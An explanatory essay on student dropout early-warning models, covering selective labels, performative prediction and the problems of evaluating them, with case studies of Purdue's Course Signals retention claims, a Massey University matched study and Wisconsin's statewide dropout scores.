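# Dropout prediction when the flagged students are also the ones helped: selective labels and feedback loops in student early-warning models and in deployed AI

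## Predicting who will drop out, and what helping those students does to the evidence

An early warning system scores students by their risk of failing or leaving, so that staff can act early. Schools use these systems to raise graduation rates, and universities use them to keep students enrolled until they finish a degree. *Early warning systems and indicators of dropping out of upper secondary school* (Bowers, 2021) reports that an average of 81% of students across the OECD countries graduate from upper secondary school, with a low of 60% in Mexico. The tools range from a short checklist of failed courses to machine-learning models fitted to more than a million records. By 2019, more than 10,000 schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh reportedly used a Microsoft application that predicts dropout.

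Early-warning models are hard to check because they are meant to change what happens to the students they flag. If an adviser reaches a flagged student in time and the student stays, the college's records show a high risk score for someone who did not leave, which looks like the model's mistake. The model also looks right if its warning helps drive a student out. Hospitals that treat patients according to a risk score have the same problem, and developers who evaluate and retrain language models on data from those models' own use may have a version of it.

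### From enrolment records to a flag

Colleges already hold most of the data needed to predict who will drop out. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (Glandorf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses twelve years of administrative data from the University of California, Irvine, covering 33,133 students who entered between 2011 and 2016 and nearly 1.5 million course enrolments. Before the first class, each student's record already has their age, ethnicity, parents' education, family income, distance from home, high school grades and entry test scores. Each term adds data on grades, credits, courses passed, changes of major and the number of terms enrolled.

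Predicting dropout also requires defining it. Glandorf and colleagues counted students as dropouts if they had taken no courses for four consecutive terms and had not completed a degree. By that rule, 13.2% of the students still in the data after their first year later dropped out. A student who transfers to another university and graduates there also counts as a dropout.

A classifier is a program that searches the records of past students, whose outcomes the college already knows, for the combination of columns that best separates those who left from those who stayed. The college can then run the fitted model on its current students to give each a risk score. Logistic regression, the traditional method, gives each column a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A random forest builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which repeatedly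 splits the students on one column at a time, and averages their predictions. Glandorf and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier and found that the random forest did best, with logistic regression close behind.

When a prediction is made matters more than which method is used. At Irvine, the most useful predictor after one year was the student's college grade average. After two years, it was the number of terms enrolled, by a wide margin. A student who has begun to skip terms is already partway to meeting the definition of a dropout, so some of the accuracy of later predictions probably comes from detecting departures already under way. Earlier predictions contain more errors but leave more time to help.

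A student is flagged when their score crosses the threshold at which the institution intends to act. The choice of threshold depends as much on staff time as on risk, since a lower one catches more of the students who will leave but also produces more false alarms. A flagged student may get a call from an adviser, tutoring, or someone to watch their attendance. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that introducing a predictive model into such a process amounts to a change of policy, because the model affects people only through what staff then decide and do.

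The help sometimes works, in part. Bowers describes a trial in 73 American schools, where an early warning programme reduced chronic absence and course failure among at-risk students within a year but did not affect the credits they earned. In another trial, with 41 high schools, treatment schools assigned a half-time staff member to monitor ninth-graders' warning signs and arrange support. Chronic absence fell there too, but there was no significant difference in course failures or credits. These modest results matter for measurement because models compute risk partly from absences and failed courses. Help this term can therefore change a student's score next term as well as the eventual outcome.

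### How colleges check a model on past cohorts

A model is usually tested on past data that was not used to fit it. Glandorf and colleagues did this with three-fold cross-validation. They divided former students into three groups, fitted the model on two of them, and compared its predictions for the third with what those students did. They repeated this so that each group served as the test once.

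The share of correct predictions is a nearly useless measure here because most students stay. Predicting that nobody at Irvine would leave after the first year would have been right 86.9% of the time, while the best model was right 90.2% of the time.

Precision is the share of flagged students who drop out, and recall is the share of dropouts whom the model flagged. Bowers and a co-author followed the grades of more than 5,000 American high school students and found that two groups, those whose grades fell and those whose low grades rose slowly, made up 25% of the students and over 90% of the dropouts. A school that flagged everyone in those groups would have a recall above 90%, but its precision would depend on how common dropout was. If one student in ten dropped out, precision would be about 36%.

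Both measures depend on the threshold, but the AUC ("area under the curve") does not. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen student who left as riskier than a randomly chosen student who stayed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At Irvine, the best model reached a respectable AUC of 0.83 after the first year and 0.91 after the second. When Bowers and colleagues used the same kind of analysis to compare 110 dropout indicators from the research literature, the vast majority did no better than guessing.

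A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed rates, so that about 30% of the students it scores at 30% leave. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) treats calibration as the basic condition for a valid probabilistic forecast. Calibration is separate from ranking. If a programming error halved every score, the order of the students and the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would all be wrong.

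Each of these measures compares a score with a recorded outcome, on the assumption that the recorded outcome is the one the model was meant to predict. That assumption is doubtful even before a college installs a model, because teachers and advisers have always helped some students. The predictors that Glandorf and colleagues describe include no record of advising or tutoring, so a student who stayed because of tutoring in 2013 is counted only as a student who stayed.

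### Two outcomes for every student

Statisticians who study cause and effect handle this by defining two outcomes for each student. The untreated outcome, Y(0), is what would happen without the extra help, and the treated outcome, Y(1), is what would happen with it. If 1 means leaving and 0 means staying, a student who stays only because of the help has Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0. Others would stay either way or leave either way, and a few may leave only because of the help. The college can record only one of the two outcomes for each student.

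An "untreated" student still gets whatever support they would have received anyway, which can be substantial. Liu and colleagues point out that an organisation without a predictive model would normally use manual rules and eligibility categories, so the fair comparison for a new system is often the old one. An untreated risk of 50% therefore means something different at a college with generous advising than at a college with none.

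To decide who needs help, a school needs to estimate Y(0), a student's outcome without help. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a school that might want to know how likely a student is to have a poor outcome if it offers no support. A model fitted to ordinary records instead estimates how likely a poor outcome is when the school helps some students and not others, as it did in the past. Such a model will underestimate the risk for students who resemble those whom help kept from a poor outcome, so it may fail to flag the students who would respond to help.

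The same confusion distorts evaluation. Coston and colleagues show that a model that predicts Y(0) well will appear to perform badly when its scores are compared with recorded outcomes, because its predictions will be systematically off for people whose outcomes were changed by treatment. They recommend measures based on Y(0) instead. Precision becomes the share of flagged people who would have had the bad outcome without treatment, and recall becomes the share of all such people whom the model flagged. Estimating these shares requires further assumptions, since no database contains Y(0) for people who received the treatment.

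### Bail, where the outcome is missing

A related problem has a better-known name, selective labels. The outcome needed to check a prediction is available only for some cases, and earlier human decisions determine which. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as its example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, partly by guessing whether the defendant will come back to court. The court finds out only if the judge grants release, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss the court date. Anyone who wants to test an algorithm against judges therefore has outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, and these are not a random sample.

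Courts still face this problem. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) asked what a developer should do with cases in which a judge had denied bail. They used Pennsylvania records to compare five ways of treating those cases, with three machine-learning models.

Dropout data has no missing outcomes, because the registrar knows whether each student left. But for students who received help, the data records what happened with that help, and those entries look exactly like everyone else's. A developer can see that outcomes are missing from the bail data, but an analyst using the student data gets no such warning and may never learn that the outcomes for flagged students measure something different from the outcomes for the rest. Coston and colleagues make the same distinction between lending data, where nobody learns whether a rejected applicant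 would have repaid, and their own setting, where they observe an outcome for every case but under different treatments.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. In theory, the two problems have the same form, since each person has two potential outcomes and the data contain only one. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, list "intervention effects" separately from selective labels. They give tutoring for at-risk students as an example of a task in which organisations direct help to people at high risk, and say that selective labels also arise in that kind of task. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the selective labels problem still more broadly, as evaluating with data from the decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve, which covers students as well as defendants.

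The narrower usage is worth keeping because the two problems lead to different mistakes. A careless analyst of bail data drops the cases with no outcome, which leaves correct outcomes for an unrepresentative group. Student data has an outcome for every student, but a careless analyst overlooks that some of those outcomes would have been different without help.

### Predictions that change what they predict

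The student data show an effect called performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. The term comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used "performative" for utterances that do something instead of describing something. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause economic activity and so upset the figures it forecast. Perdomo and co-authors (2020) expressed the idea in a mathematical form suited to machine learning.

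The effect can run in either direction, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes both in its definition. A self-negating prediction triggers action that makes it false. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a traffic service reports a clear road, and drivers switch to it and fill it. A self-fulfilling prediction triggers action that makes it true, as when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which leads the visitor to click on it.

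An early warning system is supposed to be self-negating. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes this point about models that predict which customers will leave a company or which intensive-care patients will deteriorate: they aim to prompt an action that invalidates their own prediction. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, apply it to graduation. If a district correctly identifies students who are likely to fail and then helps them successfully, the original predictions "will appear inaccurate". They distinguish two aims that people tend to run together, forecasting outcomes reliably and steering people towards better ones. They also note a simplification that the school setting allows. A risk score can affect whether a student graduates, but it cannot reach back and alter the test scores from which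 the model computed it. (With repeated scoring this holds only within each round, given what help does to absences and course failures.)

Helping students can also affect later models by changing the data used to train them. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates this cycle with data from a study of growth-mindset lessons, which encourage students to see ability as something they can develop. In the simulation, students with low predicted success are more likely to receive the lessons, the lessons can change their achievement, and the next model is trained on the changed achievement.

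A flag could do harm because, as Glandorf and colleagues point out, a warning may bias how faculty behave towards an at-risk student. A lecturer who learns that a student will probably leave may put less effort into that student, and the student may notice. Glandorf and colleagues suggest sending warnings to the students themselves or to a central advising office instead. How often faculty respond this way is an empirical question, but a college should want its accuracy figures to show when they do.

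### A worked example with 1,000 students

Suppose a college's model gives 200 of its 1,000 students a 50% risk of dropping out and flags them, and gives the other 800 a 5% risk. Suppose also that these are exactly the students' risks if they get no help.

If the college does nothing, 100 of the 200 flagged students leave, and so do 40 of the others. Precision is 100 out of 200, or 50%, and recall is 100 out of 140, or 71%. The AUC is the share of random pairs of one leaver and one stayer in which the leaver has the higher score, with ties counted as half by convention. The leaver has the higher score in 63% of pairs, the stayer does in 3%, and the scores are equal in the remaining 34%. The AUC is therefore about 0.63 + 0.17, or 0.80.

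If the college now helps every flagged student and the help halves their dropout rate, 50 of them leave instead of 100. Nothing changes for the other 800. Yet precision falls to 25%, recall to 56% (50 out of 90), and the AUC to about 0.70. The model is also no longer calibrated, since students with a score of 50% now leave at half that rate.

Finally, suppose the flag does harm because staff give up on the flagged students, and 60% of them leave. That is 120 students, 20 more than if the college had never bought the model. Precision rises to 60%, recall to 75% and the AUC to about 0.83.

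| What happens to the 200 flagged students | Flagged students who leave | All students who leave | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 100 | 140 | 50% | 71% | 0.80 |
| Help halves their dropout rate | 50 | 90 | 25% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Help brings them level with everyone else | 10 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 0.50 |
| The flag raises their dropout rate to 60% | 120 | 160 | 60% | 75% | 0.83 |

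The best result for students is the row in which help brings flagged students level with everyone else, but in that row the model appears to predict no better than chance. A college that used the AUC to choose between the rows would pick the one in which 160 students leave. The model is the same in every row, and so is its accuracy in predicting what would happen without help, with 50% precision, 71% recall and an AUC of 0.80.

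This pattern does not depend on the particular numbers. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove it for a simplified medical setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. If doctors treated no one before and now treat the patients the model rates as high-risk, a fall in the AUC after deployment means that the model did good, and a rise means that it did harm.

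A fall in AUC can mean that students are worse off if the college used to help everyone, so colleges cannot always treat a lower AUC as a good sign. Suppose a college used to tutor all 1,000 students, and tutoring halved everybody's risk. Each year 50 of the 200 high-risk students and 20 of the other 800 dropped out, 70 in all, and the model's AUC on those records would have been about 0.78. To save money, the college now tutors only the high-risk students, whom the model flags. They do as well as before, but dropout among the other 800 goes back up to 5%, and the total rises to 90. The AUC falls to 0.70 because the college stopped tutoring students who were benefiting from it.

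Calibration is a slightly better warning sign, because it shifts whenever help changes outcomes. In the example, flagged students leave at exactly the predicted 50% only if the intervention had no effect on them as a group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a version of this: a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for decisions, since it changed nothing. Yet people ordinarily treat good calibration in live use as a sign that a model is working well. A calibration error is also hard to interpret, because an observed rate of 25% among students with a score of 50% may mean that the help worked or that the model was overstating their risk all along.

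In one year's records, 50 of 200 flagged students left, as did 40 of the other 800. At least three situations would produce these figures, and an analyst could not tell them apart from the records alone. The model may be accurate and the help effective, in which case the college should expand the programme. The model may have predicted twice the true risk for the flagged students while the help did nothing, in which case the college should replace both. Or the college may have withdrawn tutoring from the other 800 students, who needed it, in which case it should restore the tutoring.

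To tell an accurate model with effective help from a poor model with useless help, the college would have to know how the flagged students would have done without help. Results from before the model was introduced give some idea of this, provided that students and ordinary support have not changed much since. Otherwise the college needs overlap, which means that staff must help some students but not others who are otherwise similar. The correction that Coston and colleagues propose depends on a condition of this kind, that every case had some chance of going without the treatment. A college that helps all 200 of its flagged students does not meet this condition.

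## Purdue's Course Signals and the disputed retention gain

Purdue University's Course Signals was one of the first early warning systems for university students, and for several years it had the best-known evidence that such a system keeps students enrolled. The evidence was a comparison of students who had taken courses with Signals and students who had not. In 2012 and 2013 Mike Caulfield, who worked in educational technology at other universities, pointed out that this comparison would favour Signals even if the system had no effect.

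### How the traffic lights worked

Course Signals predicted whether a student would do well in a single course, whereas the models at Irvine predict whether a student will leave the university. It used the student's academic background, their grades so far in the course, and their effort, measured by activity on the course website. Purdue University's *Signals tells students how they're doing even before the test* (2009) describes an algorithm that checked more than 20 data points, such as whether a student had read the assigned material or done practice exercises, and compared them with the work of earlier students.

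Course Signals compared each student's website activity with the class average because instructors used the site in different ways, according to *Instructure DIG and Student Early Warning Systems*, a retrospective on the educational technology blog e-Literate. The system also considered the student's background, so a week without logging in counted more for a student on academic probation who lived off campus than for an honours student living on campus.

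Students who logged in saw a red, yellow or green light from as early as the second week. Their instructor then sent an e-mail, text or automated voicemail, which might recommend a help session or just encourage them to carry on. The designers believed that struggling first-year students are often bad at noticing that they need help and at finding it, so the e-mails became increasingly insistent that they go to the tutoring centre.

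Purdue piloted Signals with nearly 2,000 students between 2006 and 2008, then launched it in autumn 2009 for more than 11,000 students in over 500 sections of introductory "gateway" courses. The university reported that 67% of pilot students who received a yellow or red light improved their effort and grade. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for similar students who received no warning, because some students recover from a bad start on their own.

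### The retention figures

In July 2012 EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine about technology in higher education, published an article by Matthew Pistilli and other Purdue staff. It gave four years of results for the students who entered in 2007, grouped by how many Signals courses each had taken.

| Signals courses taken | Students | Retention after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
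|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,134 | 83.44% | 73.14% | 70.47% | 69.40% |
| One | 1,311 | 96.57% | 94.13% | 89.70% | 86.50% |
| Two or more | 207 | 97.58% | 98.55% | 96.62% | 93.24% |

Four-year retention was 87.42% among students who took at least one Signals course, 18 percentage points higher than among students who took none. The first group is defined only by enrolment in a course that used Signals, so it includes both students who only ever got green lights and students who got a red light every week.

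Test scores suggest that the students who took Signals courses were not stronger than those who took none. *Course Signals*, a slide presentation by Campbell and Arnold from Purdue, gives an average SAT score of 1155 for students with no Signals course, 1133 for those with one and 1102 for those with two or more.

The graduation figures were less impressive. The four-year graduation rate was 41.20% for students with no Signals course, 45.27% for those with at least one, and 38.65% for those with two or more. Pistilli and colleagues explained that students who take several gateway courses often arrive without credit for them, so they need longer to finish. They expected the group with two or more Signals courses to overtake the others after five years.

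In September 2013, Purdue announced that taking two Signals courses raised the six-year graduation rate by 21.48% (Straumsheim, 2013, *Student retention software comes under microscope*). Pistilli called two courses "the magic number" and suggested that students change their habits once they hear the same advice from two instructors.

### Caulfield's objection

A student who leaves after one semester has taken four or five courses, while one who stays has taken about ten by the end of the year and many more by graduation. Each additional course may be one that uses Signals, so students who stay accumulate more Signals courses even if the lights never change anyone's behaviour. Grouping students by their number of Signals courses therefore partly groups them by how long they stayed.

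In *A Simple, Less Mathematical Way to Understand the Course Signals Issue*, Caulfield compares this to car accidents. People who have had many accidents live longer on average than people who have had few, because every extra year of life is another chance to have one.

Caulfield illustrated the argument with a calculation on his blog, Hapgood. He assumed that a quarter of all courses use Signals and that students end up in them by chance. A student who takes four courses and then drops out has a 42% chance of having taken exactly one Signals course and a 74% chance of having taken no more than one. (Caulfield gives the chance of two or more as 16%, but it is 26%.) A student who takes five courses in each of two semesters has about a 75% chance of having taken at least two Signals courses.

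The same assumptions give retention rates for a whole class. Suppose 1,000 students enter, 150 leave after one semester with four courses each, and 850 finish the year with ten. Purdue lost a similar share of its 2007 entrants in their first year, about 13.5%. If Signals has no effect on anyone, the class looks like this:

| Signals courses taken | Retention if 5% of courses use Signals | Retention if 25% of courses use Signals |
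|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 50% |
| One | 91% | 72% |
| Two or more | 97% | 94% |

The 5% column is close to Purdue's one-year figures of 83%, 97% and 98%, even though the system in this example has no effect. Purdue's own count of Signals courses probably made the problem worse, because it seems to have covered a student's whole time at the university. The 2007 entrants were starting their third year when Signals expanded in autumn 2009, so those who had already left could have taken only pilot courses.

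e-Literate's *Course Signals Effectiveness Data Appears to be Meaningless* describes how Alfred Essa of the publisher McGraw-Hill Education turned Caulfield's argument into a full simulation. Essa replaced "took a class using Course Signals" with "were given a chocolate" and gave the chocolates no influence on whether students stayed. Students who received chocolates still had higher retention, because those who stayed longer had more chances to receive one. Essa had earlier helped design a competing early warning product, but the simple calculation above gives the same pattern. The simulation shows that Purdue's figures could arise without any effect from Signals, though Signals may still have had one.

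### The one-course effect that faded

Caulfield also thought the argument explained a change in Purdue's results over time. Among students who entered in 2007, one-year retention was 97% for those with one Signals course and 83% for those with none. Many more courses used Signals in 2009. For students who entered that year, Caulfield's 2012 post *Course Signals and Analytics* put retention about one point lower among those with one Signals course than among those with none.

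His explanation was that a dropout's chance of having taken exactly one Signals course rises from 17% when 5% of courses use the system to 42% when 25% do. Once taking one Signals course is common among students who drop out early, it should stop predicting retention. In EDUCAUSE Review's *What the Course Signals "Kerfuffle" is About* (2013), Caulfield wrote that Essa's simulation fitted the oddities in the data much better than Purdue's causal explanation.

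In the table above, the retention rate of one-course students falls from above the class average of 85% to below it as Signals spreads, as Caulfield expected. But Purdue compared them with students who had taken no Signals courses, and that gap does not close, so this part of the argument is weaker than it looks. If a share *p* of courses use Signals, a student who takes *n* courses is *n* × *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely to take exactly one Signals course as to take none. Dividing this ratio for students who stay and take ten courses by the ratio for those who leave after four gives 2.5, whatever the value of *p*. One-course students therefore always have 2.5 times the odds of staying that no-course students have.

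The calculation also implies that retention among students with no Signals courses should fall sharply as the system spreads. But by Caulfield's reading of Purdue's figures, these students' two-year retention rose from 73% for the 2007 entrants to 82% for the 2009 entrants.

Something else must have changed, most likely the kind of student who took no Signals courses. When few courses used the system, most students missed it by chance. Once it was common in gateway courses, the students who missed it would increasingly have been those who arrived with credit for those courses and skipped them, and they were probably better prepared. Caulfield had similarly suggested in 2012 that remedial classes might use Signals more and majors with high retention might use it less. Neither explanation helps Purdue's case, because both mean that the groups differed for reasons other than the lights.

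Caulfield proposed simple fixes. Purdue could leave out students who dropped out in the first semester and compare only students with full course loads. It could also calculate retention as the share of students finishing the first year who started the second, instead of the share of all entering students who did. These changes would give the students in each group a similar number of chances to take a Signals course.

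### Purdue's reply, and the course grades

Pistilli told Straumsheim that the work was "just a straightforward analysis of retention rates" and that more research was needed. He was open to discussing access to the data but said releasing it could violate students' privacy. e-Literate's *Purdue's Non-Answer on Course Signals* replied that testing the claim required only broad outcomes, which are easy to anonymise.

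Purdue had a financial interest in the outcome of the dispute because it had licensed Signals to the software company Ellucian. The researchers were staff without the protections of tenured faculty, and e-Literate's *Purdue University Has an Ethics Problem* argued that they probably could not respond without the university's permission. In July, *NPR and Missed (Course) Signals* (Feldstein, 2014) reported that the American broadcaster NPR had repeated the claim that Signals raised retention from 83% to 97%. According to e-Literate's *68 Percent of Statistics Are Meaningless, Purdue University Edition*, a Purdue spokesman was still citing 20% higher graduation rates two years after the criticism, based on what he called "raw data".

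The critics did accept Purdue's evidence on course grades. Purdue had compared classes that used Signals with earlier classes in the same course under the same professor. In statistics, the share of students with an A or B rose from 30.45% without Signals to 56.9% with it, and the share with a D or F fell from 31.07% to 13.8%. In psychology, which had more than 2,000 students in each group, the share with an A or B rose from 56.31% to 65.16%. Slightly more psychology students withdrew from the Signals classes, but the share who withdrew or got a D or F fell from 21.2% to 16.6%.

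Caulfield's objection does not apply to these figures, because everyone in a Signals class had the system from the start and could not get more of it by staying at Purdue longer. But the comparison has another weakness, which he had noted in 2012. If the rise in retention among students without Signals came from Purdue improving generally, later classes would probably have done better anyway. An improvement of that size could explain much of the gain in psychology, but could hardly explain the near-doubling of As and Bs in statistics.

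Better grades don't necessarily keep students enrolled. Caulfield suggested that students might do well in a Signals course by taking time from their other courses, and that some students drop out because of money or family problems, which better grades don't fix.

### Immortal time bias

Epidemiologists call Purdue's error immortal time bias. It arises when researchers define a group by an event during follow-up, so that people must survive until that event to join the group. The time before the event is "immortal" because nobody in the group can have died during it. At Purdue, students in the two-course group cannot have left for good before starting a second Signals course. Purdue credited Signals with that period of guaranteed enrolment, while students who left early were mostly in the other groups.

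Purdue knew which students had stayed and which courses they had taken, but it used information from later years to sort them into groups and then compared the groups from the first day. An analyst can correct this by counting Signals courses only up to a fixed date and comparing students still enrolled on that date. Regrouping can't fix the selective labels in the bail records, because the outcomes of jailed defendants are missing.

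Immortal time bias distorts the estimate of what the help achieved, whereas in the worked example of 1,000 students, effective help made an accurate model look inaccurate. The bias made Signals look effective, and it would have made giving students chocolates look effective too.

### Matching students at the same moment

Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani (2025) tried to avoid immortal time bias in *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, a study of 1,859 at-risk students helped by a central support team at Massey University in New Zealand between 2022 and 2024. A model trained on 250,000 past student records estimated every student's probability of completing their qualification, updated daily. Its AUC was 0.891 on held-out data. Staff used this probability as one of their main guides when deciding whom to e-mail, phone or text. Most of the 1,859 students had only one recorded case of support.

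At Massey, students who stop studying without telling the university could introduce the bias. A student who receives support is normally still studying at the time, but a comparison student may have stopped weeks earlier and still be officially enrolled. Comparing the two would make the support look effective even if it did nothing.

To prevent this, Susnjak and colleagues compared students using each one's academic record from the end of the previous calendar year and risk score from the month before the support began. Each supported student could be matched only with students in the same programme and mode of study who had a similar estimated chance of receiving support. From those, the researchers chose up to two of the most similar, giving the risk score three quarters of the weight. The score depends heavily on online activity, so it should drop when a student stops studying, which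 should keep that student from being matched with someone still active.

They then adjusted for the remaining differences with a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model of who receives support with a model of how outcomes depend on students' records. Only one of the two models has to be correct, but neither can adjust for anything the university did not measure.

| Outcome at the end of the support year | Estimated difference for supported students | 95% confidence interval |
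|---|---|---|
| Courses failed that year | −0.78 | −1.34 to −0.17 |
| Courses passed that year | +0.61 | −0.45 to 1.60 |
| Share of courses passed that year | +12.8 points | −1.6 to 26.6 |
| Average grade to date | +8.8 points | 2.7 to 14.0 |
| Courses failed to date | −3.60 | −5.31 to −1.92 |
| Share of qualification completed | +7.9 points | −1.4 to 17.6 |

The clearest result for the year itself is 78 fewer failed courses for every 100 students supported. The other results for that year point in the same direction, but their intervals include zero. None of the study's 13 outcomes is whether students stayed enrolled, so the study does not test Purdue's claim. It also left out some first-year students because they had too little academic history to match.

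The figure for all failed courses to date raises a doubt about the matching. Supported students had 3.6 fewer failures in total but only 0.78 fewer in the year of support. Only 78 of the 1,859 received support in more than one year, and support cannot undo earlier failures. Most of the difference must therefore come from earlier years, which suggests that the supported students already had better records than their matches or that the statistical adjustment introduced a difference. Susnjak and colleagues report that the groups were similar on most measured characteristics, with moderate differences in age and length of enrolment. If the groups still differed in past failures after matching, that difference could explain some of the improvement during the support year.

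Some immortal time bias may also remain. A supported student with poor grades who still attends can have the same risk score as a comparison student with good grades who has stopped logging in. Susnjak and colleagues acknowledge that a student who has mentally given up but still logs in occasionally could also get through the matching. Comparison students also had to have no recorded support at any point in the three years. Students who stayed longer had more chances to receive support and be excluded from the comparison group, so that group could contain too many early leavers.

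### What motivation could still explain

Susnjak and colleagues also tested how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn their results. They assumed that a hidden factor made one student in a matched pair more likely to receive support than the other, and checked whether the result would remain statistically significant in the worst case. The result for courses failed in the support year remained significant even when the hidden factor multiplied the odds of support by 2.5. They tried no higher value, so the result might also hold under a stronger hidden factor.

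Odds of 2.5 to 1 mean that, of two students who look alike on paper, one has a 71% chance of being the one who receives support. Motivation could plausibly affect selection that much if staff were more likely to open a case for students who answered their calls. Motivated students would also be more likely to pass without help. The risk score captures some motivation through online activity, but it cannot distinguish a student who logs in and wants help from one who logs in and ignores every message. Staff may instead have chosen students whose problems were worse than their scores suggested, in which case the study would underestimate the benefit.

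The sensitivity analysis gives less support for the size of the effect than for its existence. It used the raw differences within matched pairs, whereas the estimate of 0.78 fewer failures comes from the doubly robust method and has an interval that extends down to 0.17. A hidden factor too weak to explain the whole difference could still explain much of it. Random assignment, as in the advising trial at eleven American universities, addresses differences in motivation by making motivated students equally likely to be in either group.

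## Wisconsin's statewide dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction scored public school students in the middle grades by their chance of finishing high school on time. The department later gave outside researchers nearly a decade of data from this Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). Because a formula decided who received the label "high risk", students who narrowly got the label and those who narrowly missed it should have been about equally motivated. The researchers could therefore test the system by comparing these two groups. Susnjak and colleagues could not do this at Massey, where staff chose whom to contact and a student's motivation may have influenced the choice.

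Wisconsin has one of the highest graduation rates in the United States, at around 90%, but also one of the widest gaps between groups. In 2019–20 over 94% of White students graduated on time, against 75% of Black students. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reports in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that the state's education department asked in 2011 for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. The governor, Scott Walker, cut that money along with nearly $800 million of other school funding. The department turned to prediction, and schools got dropout scores without the grants that might have paid for help.

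### From a school record to a risk label

DEWS used more than 40 features. Most described the student: test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, sex, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. Others described the student's year group, including its size, its average test scores and the share of its students who were not White. The department combined several kinds of model, including random forests and gradient-boosted trees, the latter of which add decision trees one at a time, each trained to correct errors left by the earlier ones.

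The scores ran from 0 to 100 and estimated a student's chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. A low score meant a high risk, and a student who graduated a year late counted the same as one who dropped out. High school counsellors mainly used the scores to decide which incoming ninth-graders to look at first, so the score based on a student's eighth-grade record mattered most.

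Each year the department fitted a new model for each grade to the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. Eighth-graders take more than four years to finish high school, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The earliest available scores date from 2013–14, so three of those five cohorts had received scores, and the training data already included the effects of any help those scores had prompted.

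The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives the rule for turning scores into labels. Students were labeled high risk if their score plus its margin of error was below 78.5, low risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. The margin was about 3 points for nearly all students, so "high risk" usually meant a score below about 75.5 and "low risk" a score above about 81.5.

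Officials chose a threshold of 78.5 because it put a suitable number of students in each category, and schools could set their own. The "high risk" label is easy to misread. A student with a 75% chance of graduating received it because 75% is well below the state average, although that student would probably graduate.

### What schools did with the scores

The department recommended, but did not require, that schools attend to high-risk students first. Knowles, who had built the system, wrote with Clune in *Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (2016) that the policy often had just enough power to reach an administrator's desk. They also cited an unpublished study of middle school principals, which found that the link between the scores and actual help was weaker than it could be. Many schools knew that their own lists of at-risk students did not always match the state's.

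Login records from 2018 to 2021 show that staff in about two thirds of districts opened the scores at least once a year. In an informal survey by The Markup, 38% of the 80 districts that replied said they used the predictions. Both figures may be right, since staff can open the scores without using them. Sara Croney, superintendent of the Maple district, told The Markup that the state "just handed us the data" and left schools to figure it out.

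Schools also differed in what they did for flagged students. In Racine, middle schools once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme. The programme included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom, which is very different from tutoring. Liu and colleagues note that nobody systematically collected data on how schools responded to the scores, so an analyst cannot tell from the state's records which students received help.

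### More graduates than the scores implied

The main evaluation is *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* by Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2025. They compared eighth-grade scores with graduation records for about 215,000 students in four cohorts.

| Label | Share of students each year | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
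| High risk | 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | 83% | nearly 97% |

The labels separated students by risk. But the AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 Knowles estimated in 2015, and the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating. White students with a score of about 35 graduated roughly 80% of the time, as did students of other races with a score of about 60.

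Perdomo and colleagues call this miscalibration benign, because students with higher scores still graduated more often and schools mostly used the scores to rank students. This reasoning holds only when comparing students in the same group. A school that helped students in order from the lowest score would reach the White student with a 35 before the Black student with a 60, though both had the same chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues make this point themselves, and conclude that the scores may have systematically placed disadvantaged students lower in the queue.

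Effective help would explain why so many low-scoring students graduated. It would raise graduation rates most among students with low scores, which fits the data, because scores near the threshold were close to the actual graduation rates. Moderate-risk students had scores of around 78.5, and 83% of them graduated. Effective help would also lower the AUC, as it did in the example of the 1,000 students.

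For this explanation to hold, help would have had to raise the graduation rate of White students with a score of 35 by about 45 percentage points, even though a third of districts never opened the scores in a typical year. It would also have had to do more for White students than for others. Yet the districts that logged in most were somewhat larger and poorer, with lower graduation rates and slightly more Black residents. These correlations are weak, but they are evidence against the explanation.

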